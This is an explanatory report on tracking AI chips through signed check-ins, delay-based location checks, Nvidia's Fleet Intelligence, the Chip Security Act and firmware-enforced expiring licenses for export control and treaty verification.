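# How check-ins and expiring licenses reveal that AI chips have gone dark

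## What check-ins, licenses and silence mean for AI chips

Check-ins and expiring licenses are two proposed ways of keeping track of artificial intelligence (AI) chips in someone else's building. With check-ins, each chip sends a signed message to an outside body at set intervals to show that it is still there. With licenses, each chip periodically needs a new signed permission and stops working without one. A chip that has been smuggled away or disconnected from the network sends no messages and receives no new permissions, and both schemes treat this silence as evidence that the chip may have been moved or disconnected.

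AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most of the well-known ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012. Training a leading model often takes thousands of these chips, wired together in a data center. Most of the current disputes are about chips designed by Nvidia, an American company.

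### Why governments track the chips

A trained AI model is a file that people can copy and send abroad in an afternoon, but hardware is harder to move. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control it. Large AI projects need so many chips and so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. Sellers can withhold a physical object from a buyer much more easily than an algorithm. Computing power is easy to measure. Only a handful of companies can design the chips, make them, or build the machines that print them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which controls should follow, including remote enforcement through the chip's own hardware. They also warn of risks to privacy and of too much power in too few hands.

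Most of these advantages are strongest when the chips leave the factory. After delivery, the buyer can resell the chips, and neither the seller nor its government can easily track how many are in each place. Check-ins are an attempt to make that count possible.

Export control is one setting for check-ins and expiring licenses. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a recurring problem of legally exported chips later being diverted to China. So the question for each exported chip is whether a smuggler has moved it. The operator, the company or state that holds and runs the chips, is usually a private firm in this setting. The verifier, which receives the check-ins and judges compliance,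 would most likely be a regulator such as the US Commerce Department.

The other setting is an agreement between rival states to limit AI development. No such agreement exists yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They would first locate the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then keep monitoring the chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because hidden sites may be hard to find and because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run that a treaty forbids. The verifier, which could be a treaty organization or the rival state itself, needs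 to know whether a declared chip has left the monitored stock.

Inspectors could do much of this work today by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Operators could avoid those visits if the chip itself, or a second processor beside it, could remotely prove roughly where the chip is. But Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed still needed years of research and development.

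The two settings also differ in who is trying to cheat. A smuggler wants to profit from resale, which limits how much he will spend on cheating. A state has laboratories and intelligence services, and often controls the power grid and telecommunications around the site. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary of that kind. A check-in that is good enough to catch resellers may be of little use against a state.

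### Keys, signatures and nonces

Every design of this kind starts with a device key, a long, random secret number that the manufacturer stores in the chip or the chip generates itself, and that should never leave the chip. A second number, the public key, is mathematically linked to the device key. Anybody may hold a copy, because working back from it to the device key would take an impractical amount of computing. The chip uses the device key to compute a digital signature, a short string specific to one message. Anybody with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the device key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

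An enrolled chip is one whose identity and key the verifier has on record and which has a duty to check in. A check-in, which engineers also call a heartbeat, could then go like this:

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a number that it uses only once.
2. The chip puts the nonce into a message along with its identity and signs the whole with its device key.
3. The verifier looks up the public key that it recorded at enrollment, checks the signature, and checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent and that the answer has come before the deadline.

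The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could store valid answers while the chip was still in its rack, sell the chip, and play the answers back for months. The verifier can conclude from a valid answer to the nonce that something holding the device key was working after the nonce was sent, but it does not yet know where that something was or what else it was doing.

A check-in can carry an attestation, the chip's signed statement of its identity and of the firmware or software it runs. Firmware is the built-in software that controls the hardware. Typically the chip computes and signs a short fingerprint of its firmware, and the verifier checks the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. This check matters because an operator who can replace the firmware can also change what the chip reports.

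Licenses use the same tools in the opposite direction. The authorizer, whoever holds the keys that sign licenses, issues a signed message that lets a particular chip do a limited amount of work or run for a limited time. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into it, counts down, and stops working at zero. In an online scheme, the chip supplies the nonce this time, so the operator cannot reuse an old license. The authorizer may be the verifier, the manufacturer, or several parties who have to sign together. These licenses are unrelated to export licenses, which are a government's legal permission to sell the chip.

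### Informing and disabling

A heartbeat informs the verifier but leaves the chip running. If the message doesn't arrive, people must decide whether to call the operator, send an inspector, impose a penalty or do nothing. An expiring license disables the chip unless the authorizer renews it, whether or not anyone is watching. The authorizer therefore doesn't have to reach a stolen chip to stop it.

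| What happens | Heartbeat only | Expiring license only |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a chip and keeps it offline | The check-ins stop and the verifier has a silent chip to ask about. The thief has a working one. | The chip runs until its current license expires and then stops, even if nobody has missed it. |
| A government or an armed group seizes a whole site in place | If the captor leaves the network connected, check-ins keep arriving from the usual place. If the captor disconnects it, the whole site goes silent at once. The chips run either way. | The chips stop once the captor disconnects the site or the authorizer refuses to renew. If renewals go out automatically, the chips keep running. |
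| A digger cuts the site's only cable | The whole site goes silent, as it might after a seizure. Honest work continues. | Honest work stops when the licenses run out, unless someone delivers renewals another way. |
| A chip breaks | One chip goes silent, as it would after a theft. | There is nothing left to disable. |

Check-ins and licenses both work poorly when someone seizes the chips in place. The captor has the building, the chips, the keys inside them and the connection to the outside, so a bare check-in looks the same after the seizure as it did before. A license helps only if the authorizer learns of the seizure some other way and withholds the next renewal. If the authorizer renews every chip's license on request without asking questions, the scheme protects against disconnection and little else.

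Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when it cannot renew its permission, and fail-open if it keeps working. A heartbeat on its own is fail-open, but a strict license is fail-closed, so any long network fault, such as one caused by a cut cable, becomes an outage for people who have broken no rule. Designers can reduce this problem by allowing a grace period after a missed check-in before silence has consequences, but a thief gets the same grace period as an honest operator with a broken cable.

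A designer can combine check-ins with licensing by making a chip request each license renewal online, because the authorizer can log the requests and notice when they stop. Check-ins alone cannot stop a chip. Some designs license chips offline, so the license still expires on schedule but the authorizer may learn nothing about the chip between renewals.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a working example of a system that monitors chips without disabling them. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as a lightweight program on the customer's servers that reports data about the GPUs, with no built-in GPS locator or remote off switch.

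Which function a government will accept probably depends on who holds the keys. A firm that wants American chips may have to accept an American authorizer as a condition of sale. A rival state would probably be less willing, because an authorizer in the other country could shut down its data centers in a crisis by not renewing their licenses. A heartbeat looks easier for rivals to agree on, though it gives the verifier only a report and no way to stop the chips.

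### Why silence is hard to interpret

Here, a chip is silent, or has gone dark, when it misses a due check-in or license renewal for any reason. Silence is hard to interpret mainly because it has many possible causes. A smuggler may have the chip, but it may also be that a power supply has burned out, a technician has shut down the rack for maintenance, or a firmware update has broken the reporting program.

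Chips can also go silent because of network problems. A network partition leaves the chips and the verifier's servers running but unable to reach one another. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a server or connection with so much junk traffic that genuine messages cannot get through. Such an attack on the verifier could make thousands of compliant chips appear to go dark at once. Some sites, including military and intelligence facilities, use an air gap to keep intruders out, which means they have no network connection to the outside. A chip at such a site can deliver a check-in only if someone carries the message across.

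The operator controls most of these causes. It manages the power, the local network, the maintenance schedule and access to the server hall, and a state operator may also control the national network. An operator that plans to remove chips can therefore arrange an innocent-looking reason for the silence in advance. It can also let real faults accumulate until the verifier tires of asking about them.

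Suppose a verifier watches 10,000 chips, and in a given week ordinary faults silence 1 percent of the honest chips and a smuggler takes one chip. The verifier then sees about 101 silent chips, each with roughly a 1 percent chance of being the stolen one. Silence is strong evidence of theft only if honest chips seldom go silent, and the operator largely controls how often they do.

A stolen chip may also keep checking in. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key (the device key) the main security issue for remote location checks, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. A thief could put the extracted key in an ordinary computer at the old address and keep the check-ins going while the chip itself worked elsewhere. Check-ins also reveal little about a chip that stays where it belongs but serves the wrong customer. According to The Standard, some Chinese firms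 rent computing power from overseas data centers full of Nvidia chips, and those chips could check in on time from the right address throughout.

This matters most in a breakout, when an operator or state tries to use governed chips for forbidden work before others can stop it. Notice time is the period from the start of the breakout until the verifier has grounds to act. It can end well after the first missed message, because the verifier must first wait out the grace period and rule out a cable or power supply fault.

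### Where the idea stood at the end of 2026

Location reporting for exported AI chips was close to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for these chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act had cleared its last committee hurdle on December 3 for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

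After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue between the United States and China on AI risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) pointed out that neither the dialogue nor the channel included any means of verification or enforcement. It classed both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they may build.

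Verification does not appear to have entered the official talks since. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found it in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave November 27 as the date of the dialogue's next round. No account of that round seems to have appeared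 by early December.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on verification. Such cooperation faces clear political obstacles. VOA quotes Trump as opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

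China's effort to build its own chips is also a practical obstacle. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were still allowed to buy while China tried to make its own. If that continues, any limit the two states agreed on would have to cover chips that no American company designed, and American officials would have to decide whether to trust device keys installed by Chinese manufacturers.

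## Choosing what each check-in must prove

A valid answer to a nonce proves only that something holding the right key was running a moment ago. An export regulator also wants to know whether the chip is still in the country the seller shipped it to. A party to a treaty wants to know whether the chip is still in the declared building and running the agreed firmware. Each of these facts needs its own evidence, either in the message or in its timing, and proving most of them requires the operator to give up some privacy.

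### One check-in, step by step

Take a chip that a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has bought under a US export license. The verifier has a landmark server nearby, which is a computer that the verifier trusts and whose position it knows. A full check-in adds a clock and a firmware check to the basic exchange of nonce and signature:

1. The landmark server starts a clock as it sends the nonce.
2. The chip includes a fingerprint of its firmware in the message that it signs.
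3. The landmark server stops the clock when the signed message arrives, and passes the message and the elapsed time to the verifier.
4. The verifier finds the chip's entry in its register and compares. Besides the signature and the nonce, it checks that the fingerprint is on the list of approved firmware and that the reply came quickly enough for a chip at the registered site.

Different failures suggest different causes. If the signature is invalid, whatever answered probably doesn't hold the enrolled key. An unknown fingerprint could mean tampering, or that a technician installed an update before the verifier had added it to the list. A late reply may mean that the chip is too far away or that the network is busy.

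A signature is much harder to fake than a label. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which servers were sent to China illegally and inspectors were shown non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. A non-working replica can't sign a nonce. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could use serial numbers as a first screen, then confirm by asking a powered-on chip for an attestation.

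The comparison in step 4 depends on an accurate register, and the United States doesn't yet have a suitable one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, holds license applications and export filings. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these records add up shipments over time and don't show what is in a given building today. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from one group of pre-approved data centers, and it could extend that requirement to others. Without a record of this kind, a verifier could confirm that a chip is genuine but not know where it should be.

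### Turning a delay into a distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The main alternative is to time the chip's reply, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light.

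Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. The verifier multiplies that speed by the round-trip time and halves the result, since the signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through ordinary optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark server. Radio links and some special fibers carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who suspects that the operator has such a link should use the higher speed, which gives a limit of 1,500 km.

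Both figures are outer limits. The chip is usually much closer, because cable detours, router queues and the chip's own computing time all delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away. The verifier can reduce the error by repeating the check many times and keeping the fastest reply, since a reply can't be early by accident.

For the chip in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 10 ms is enough. The nearest likely place for a data center in China is the island of Hainan, more than 1,800 km away, so that reply time rules out China even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark server there would have to receive a reply in under about a millisecond to rule out a site just across the border.

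The time the chip takes to sign can spoil the measurement. If signing takes 20 ms, even a chip in the next room answers after 20 ms, and the verifier can conclude only that it is within 2,000 km, or 3,000 km at the higher speed. That range again includes Hainan. Designers can avoid this by splitting the exchange in two. The chip first returns a short code that it can compute almost instantly from the nonce and a secret it has prepared, and the landmark server times only that reply. The chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards, when speed no longer matters.

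More landmark servers narrow the area. If two servers are 1,600 km apart and the chip is within 1,000 km of each, it must be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area about 400 km wide and 1,200 km long. That may be small enough to identify the country, but it is far too large to identify the building. Even a round trip of 1 ms shows only that the chip is within 100 km of the server, and a circle of that radius around a large city may contain dozens of data centers.

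This limit matters more for treaties than for export controls. To keep chips out of China, a regulator can often make do with locating them to within a circle several hundred kilometers wide. But a state that wants to break a treaty can truck its chips to an undeclared site 50 km away, within its own borders, and the extra half millisecond of delay would be lost in the network's ordinary variation. To confirm that the chips were still in the declared building, someone would have to visit it or watch it with cameras.

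Timing also works only when a chip has power and a connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can't detect diversion while chips are in transit. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens at this stage, often through a shell company in a third country that relabels the chips and then disappears. A verifier could narrow the gap by enrolling each chip before it leaves the factory and setting a deadline for its first check-in. If a chip never arrived, the verifier would at least see that it had missed the deadline.

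Delay-based checks look cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the network of landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The server estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer. Researchers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chips, using rented cloud servers as landmarks. But a demonstration on chips whose operators cooperate doesn't prove that the method would work against an operator who wanted to defeat it.

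### What else the message can carry

A check-in can include more than identity and location. Each addition prevents some form of cheating but also gives the verifier information the operator might prefer to keep private.

| Item | What the verifier gains | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An enrolled key is in use, so the chip probably still exists and works | The number of chips it holds and the times when it switches them on |
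| Location | The chip is within some distance of a landmark server | The rough position of the site, or the exact address if the message includes coordinates |
| Firmware version | The chip runs approved code, which makes the rest of the message more credible | A list of machines with outdated firmware, which would help an attacker |
| Usage count | How much work the chip has done since the last check-in | Its volume of business and the timing of its training runs |
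| Links to neighboring chips | Whether the chip is still in the same server or cluster, and how large that cluster is | The layout of its network and the size of the largest job it can run |

A check-in must at least prove the chip's identity. Proof that the firmware is unaltered is almost as important, because altered firmware could report a false usage count or false neighbors and the chip would sign the result. For export controls, a verifier could probably make do with identity, firmware and location, because it needs to know whether the chip has left the country, and a count of computations doesn't help much with that.

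Under a treaty that limits training runs, chips may be exactly where the operator declared them and still be doing forbidden work, so usage counts and neighbor links become much more valuable. A chip listed as a spare that has run at full load for a month is worth asking about, as is a group of 64 chips that turns out to have links to thousands of others. But a rival state would be most reluctant to hand over this data, because together the counts and links reveal the schedule of its largest AI projects.

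Verifiers can ask for less than the full data. A separate service could look at the details and report only whether the chip passed. Or the operator could report a total for the whole site and keep the figure for each chip for an inspection. Delay-based location checks are already fairly discreet because they don't touch the data that the chip is processing and, as Scher and Thiergart observed in their survey of treaty verification, may reveal only a general location.

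None of the items shows whether a foreign customer is renting the chip over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed that problem in a separate rule on remote access, which it announced on November 16, 2026, according to the Indian news agency IANS.

### When the messages keep arriving

When a chip stops checking in, the verifier at least knows that something has changed. It is harder to detect that someone has moved or altered a chip if it keeps sending valid messages.

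In a relay, the chip moves but a small computer stays at the old address, forwards each nonce to the chip and sends the signed answer back. The key is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the firmware is in order, so only the response time can reveal the relay. If the chip has gone from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, each exchange takes at least 25 ms longer over fiber and about 17 ms longer even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A relay to Singapore, roughly 300 km away, adds only about 3 ms, which a verifier with a 10 ms limit could easily miss.

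Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheats can also make a chip seem closer by using dark fiber, spare cable that can be leased as a private line. The signal still obeys the physical limit, but it can fool a verifier who tightens the distance estimate by assuming ordinary internet speeds. If normal traffic in a region covers only 100 km per millisecond because of detours, a 10 ms round trip suggests the chip is within 500 km, but a direct private line could reach twice as far in that time. The safe choice is to calculate with the fastest possible signal and accept a larger circle. To keep the circle small enough to be useful, the verifier then needs more landmark servers, particularly near countries where it expects diversion.

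Timing doesn't help against a copied device key, because a computer that holds the copy can answer on time from the old address. The first defense is to make the key hard to copy by keeping it in a protected part of the chip that never releases it. More ambitious designs add an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Giving every chip a separate key also limits the damage, because each key a thief extracts works for only one chip. The verifier should also watch for the same key being used in two places, though this won't catch a thief who keeps the real chip permanently offline.

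In that case the verifier needs a check that doesn't rely on the key. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which BIS would pick chips by serial number and ask the owner to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An operator who had only copied keys would have no chip to send. The burden on honest owners seems tolerable, because data centers already replace faulty chips. In a fleet of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica, and a rival state seems very unlikely to agree to send its chips to an American embassy. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to go to the chips instead.

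Attackers can also target the landmark servers, since anyone who controls one can report false times. The verifier can reduce this risk by comparing several landmarks run by different organizations, so that one compromised server's times conflict with the rest. The fingerprint is the main defense against altered firmware, but only if it's computed by a part of the chip that the operator can't rewrite. If the altered firmware computes its own fingerprint, it can report the approved one.

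### Fleet Intelligence, the tool in use

Nvidia already runs something close to a check-in system. It announced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of GPUs, and made it generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it will require some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia said that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would also check customers' sites after delivery.

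According to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide, the customer installs an agent, a small background program, on each of its servers, and Nvidia hosts the service that receives the agent's data. The agent collects power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and the condition of the links between chips. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can't change the server's configuration, and has published its source code.

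The service keeps a record for each server. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, a reference page for programmers, lists the record's fields, which include the chips' serial numbers and firmware versions, the server's network addresses, a city with coordinates, and the results of the nonce and signature checks. The page doesn't explain how the service works out the coordinates. Before the release, TRT World cited an Nvidia official who said the software would estimate location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. A second label, the "compute zone", groups servers by site. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the customer's own agent supplies that label, so an auditor should treat it as a declaration by the operator.

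Fleet Intelligence has two kinds of check-in. The agent sends a regular heartbeat, which shows that a program is running on an enrolled server. The second kind, attestation, happens once a day or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its own state, a separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values for the GPU's firmware, and Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail. A customer who modified the agent could withhold the measurements, but couldn't forge a pass without the GPU's key.

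Nvidia supports this attestation only on its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers can also enroll older chips, such as the H100 and A100, but the service then depends on what the agent reports. This is a serious gap for export enforcement. Transformer cites a New York Times report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold the H100.

The customer can also turn the agent off. It runs as ordinary software on the server, above the driver that controls the GPU, according to Nvidia's *Architecture* guide. Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives one command that stops the agent and another that deletes its credentials, after which it sends nothing until someone enrolls it again. Customers need these commands when they retire a machine or fix a fault. A customer who wanted to sell some chips could also use them, and the first sign would be that the messages stopped.

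Nvidia's service can show a server as online, offline or unknown. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a "last seen" time, which is the time of the latest heartbeat if the server is online and otherwise the time when the service first found it offline. They also describe a chart of the share of machines online over the past 10 days. Customers can have the service automatically remove machines after a set time offline, but this option is off by default. Nvidia's *List node removal history* describes a log of removals that distinguishes machines the system removed from those a user deleted.

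An auditor can find the same history in the inventory report, which lists removed machines and their removal dates. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* offers a version with Nvidia's digital signature, so the auditor can tell whether the customer has edited the file. But the customer controls how long the service keeps its data, and the default was 365 days in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

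It is much less clear what happens to an operator whose chips stop reporting. Nvidia hadn't disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia's technical documents describe how an offline machine is displayed, but they don't set a grace period or require anyone to explain the outage. The announcement also mentions audits, which suggests that officials will check the records periodically rather than watch them live. If so, a chip could go months without reporting before anyone in government noticed.

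If Nvidia found smuggled GPUs in China, it could probably use the data to work out how they got there, according to Tom's Hardware. But a smuggler has little reason to install the agent. A more useful clue is a chip that Nvidia sold but that is missing from the buyer's reports. Finding one requires comparing those reports with sales records, which is difficult because, as Avellar and Grunewald describe, many chips reach their users through server makers, distributors and small resellers.

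### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over backdoors

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company's policy into a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Eastland reported that by December 3 it was on its way into the annual defense bill.

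The bill text that Avellar and Grunewald quote would require exported chips to have location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", but it doesn't name a technique. Delay-based checks would qualify, and the Commerce Department would have to decide what else does. The bill gave 180 days after enactment to put the verification in place.

As introduced, the bill also required a company with an export license to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it. A missed check-in means that the company can't reach the chip, which is not yet credible information that the chip is elsewhere. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department specifies that a chip must be reported after a certain number of days without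 contact, an exporter could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

Transformer reported in 2025 that two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, had asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to review their technical feasibility first. Critics of the deadline noted that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the remaining work could take as little as six months. Nvidia has since released attestation and some form of location reporting as software, which supports Petrie's argument, at least for the newest chips.

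China's top cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could act as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems, and Nvidia denied it, according to TRT World. When Nvidia announced the monitoring tool in December 2025, it repeated that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" (a kill switch disables a chip remotely). Transformer suggested that Nvidia saw backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers lose trust in it. Buyers who distrust American chips might turn to Huawei, whose chips the checks would not cover.

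Supporters of location checks answer that neither the delay-based method nor the bill requires a backdoor or a kill switch. They are right on that point, because a chip that signs a nonce gives the sender no access to the data it is processing. But the regulator's suspicion has some basis. Anyone can read the source code of Nvidia's agent, while the firmware inside the chip is closed and Nvidia can change it with an update. A Chinese customer therefore has to trust that no later version will do more than report a location. Using any Nvidia chip requires the same kind of trust, with or without location checks, so the bill adds less to the risk than the dispute suggests.

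## Making chips stop when their license runs out

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but cannot stop them. Some researchers want AI chips to enforce an expiring license by themselves, without a network connection, an idea they call offline licensing. A stolen chip would be worth little once its last license ran out.

Such a lock is less useful to a verifier who wants to know which chips have gone dark. Whether a missing renewal is informative depends on what the license counts and what happens to the license when the chip loses power.

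### Where offline licensing comes from

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They compared these licenses to the product keys that unlock paid software. Each data-center AI chip would contain a security module, a protected circuit that checks whether the firmware is up to date and, where the rules require it, whether the chip has a current operating license. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. A regulator could use the module to block the chips of an owner who had bought them in violation of an export agreement or had refused a legally required verification.

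Much of the technology already exists. iPhones won't install unauthorized apps, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its own data centers haven't been compromised. But manufacturers don't usually design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and under a licensing scheme that attacker may be the chip's owner. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

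Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, proposed a similar scheme in the same month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any such scheme into three parts: a license, a meter that measures how much of the license the chip has used, and a throttling action that limits the chip once the license is used up. The throttling can be partial. A chip without a license might still do arithmetic but lose its fast transfers to memory, which would make it nearly useless for training large models.

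The meter could count arithmetic operations, data sent to memory or to other chips, energy used, clock cycles or time. GPUs already have counters for many of these, which programmers use to diagnose slow software. Users can reset those counters, so a license would need a separate meter that they can't reset.

The choice of meter depends partly on what the authorizer wants to control. An export regulator mostly wants to switch off a diverted chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* concentrates on that use, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies licensing to a treaty. Each chip would get a budget of arithmetic operations, and anyone training a model above a certain size would have to ask for more. An international body could then pause large training runs by declining to issue new licenses, even for chips already in their owners' data centers.

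### A lock in the firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme, kept as simple as possible, that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update to chips it has already sold. The license is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and a license ID. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The regulator signs the file with its private key.

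A chip with this firmware does the following:

1. When someone turns it on, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and it won't start with any other.
2. It looks for a license in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. The license must name this chip, have a higher ID than any license the chip has used before, allow a sensible number of cycles (a negative number fails), and carry a valid signature from the regulator.
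3. If it finds no such license, it reports that it has none, requests one, and does no computing until it gets it.
4. If it finds one, it records the license ID as used, adds the allowed cycles to its meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The checks in step 2 stop the easiest kinds of fraud. Without the chip's ID, an operator could run a thousand chips on one license, and without the license ID he could reuse the same file forever. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the check in step 1 prevents an owner from swapping in his own key and signing his own licenses.

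Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track the time a chip spends in use. His example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A data-center GPU might run at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the license lasts

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

If an operator slowed the same chip to 1.2 GHz, the license would last about 9.6 days. The regulator can therefore estimate when a busy chip will need its next license, but can't predict the exact day.

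The design needs two hardware features besides the firmware check. The first is rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware without the lock. The second is a small amount of non-volatile memory that the owner can't rewrite, which is needed to record which licenses the chip has used. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 probably has both, though he couldn't tell how much of the memory was free. He suggests it might be tens or hundreds of bits.

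With so little memory, the regulator would have to issue longer licenses. Suppose a chip has 100 spare bits and each license permanently uses up one. At 6.8 days per license, the bits run out in less than two years. To last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days, so a thief who took a freshly licensed chip could use it for about 18 days instead of seven. As a fallback for chips without enough secure memory, Petrie proposes that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it.

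He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that a sturdier version would take six. He also recommended some less essential features, such as having the chip compare several meters and discard the rest of its current license if the meters disagreed.

The main weakness is that everything depends on one piece of firmware. If the manufacturer signs a version with a serious bug, owners can keep using that version on any chip whose rollback counter still allows it. Owners of chips already sold would also have to install the lock, and Petrie suggests making this a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. He expects that a determined attacker could unlock some chips, but thinks that reliably unlocking thousands would be hard. The lock may therefore be enough to stop a smuggler, though perhaps not a state.

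### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed a stronger design that would have to be built into new chips. It replaces the single lock with thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to its address. If even a few of these operations fail, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat a very large number of blocks without damaging the circuits right next to them.

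Each block works independently:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and blocks its piece of the work.
2. It generates a random nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit, and checks that the license matches its own nonce. If both are right, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
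5. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops its piece of the work until another license arrives.

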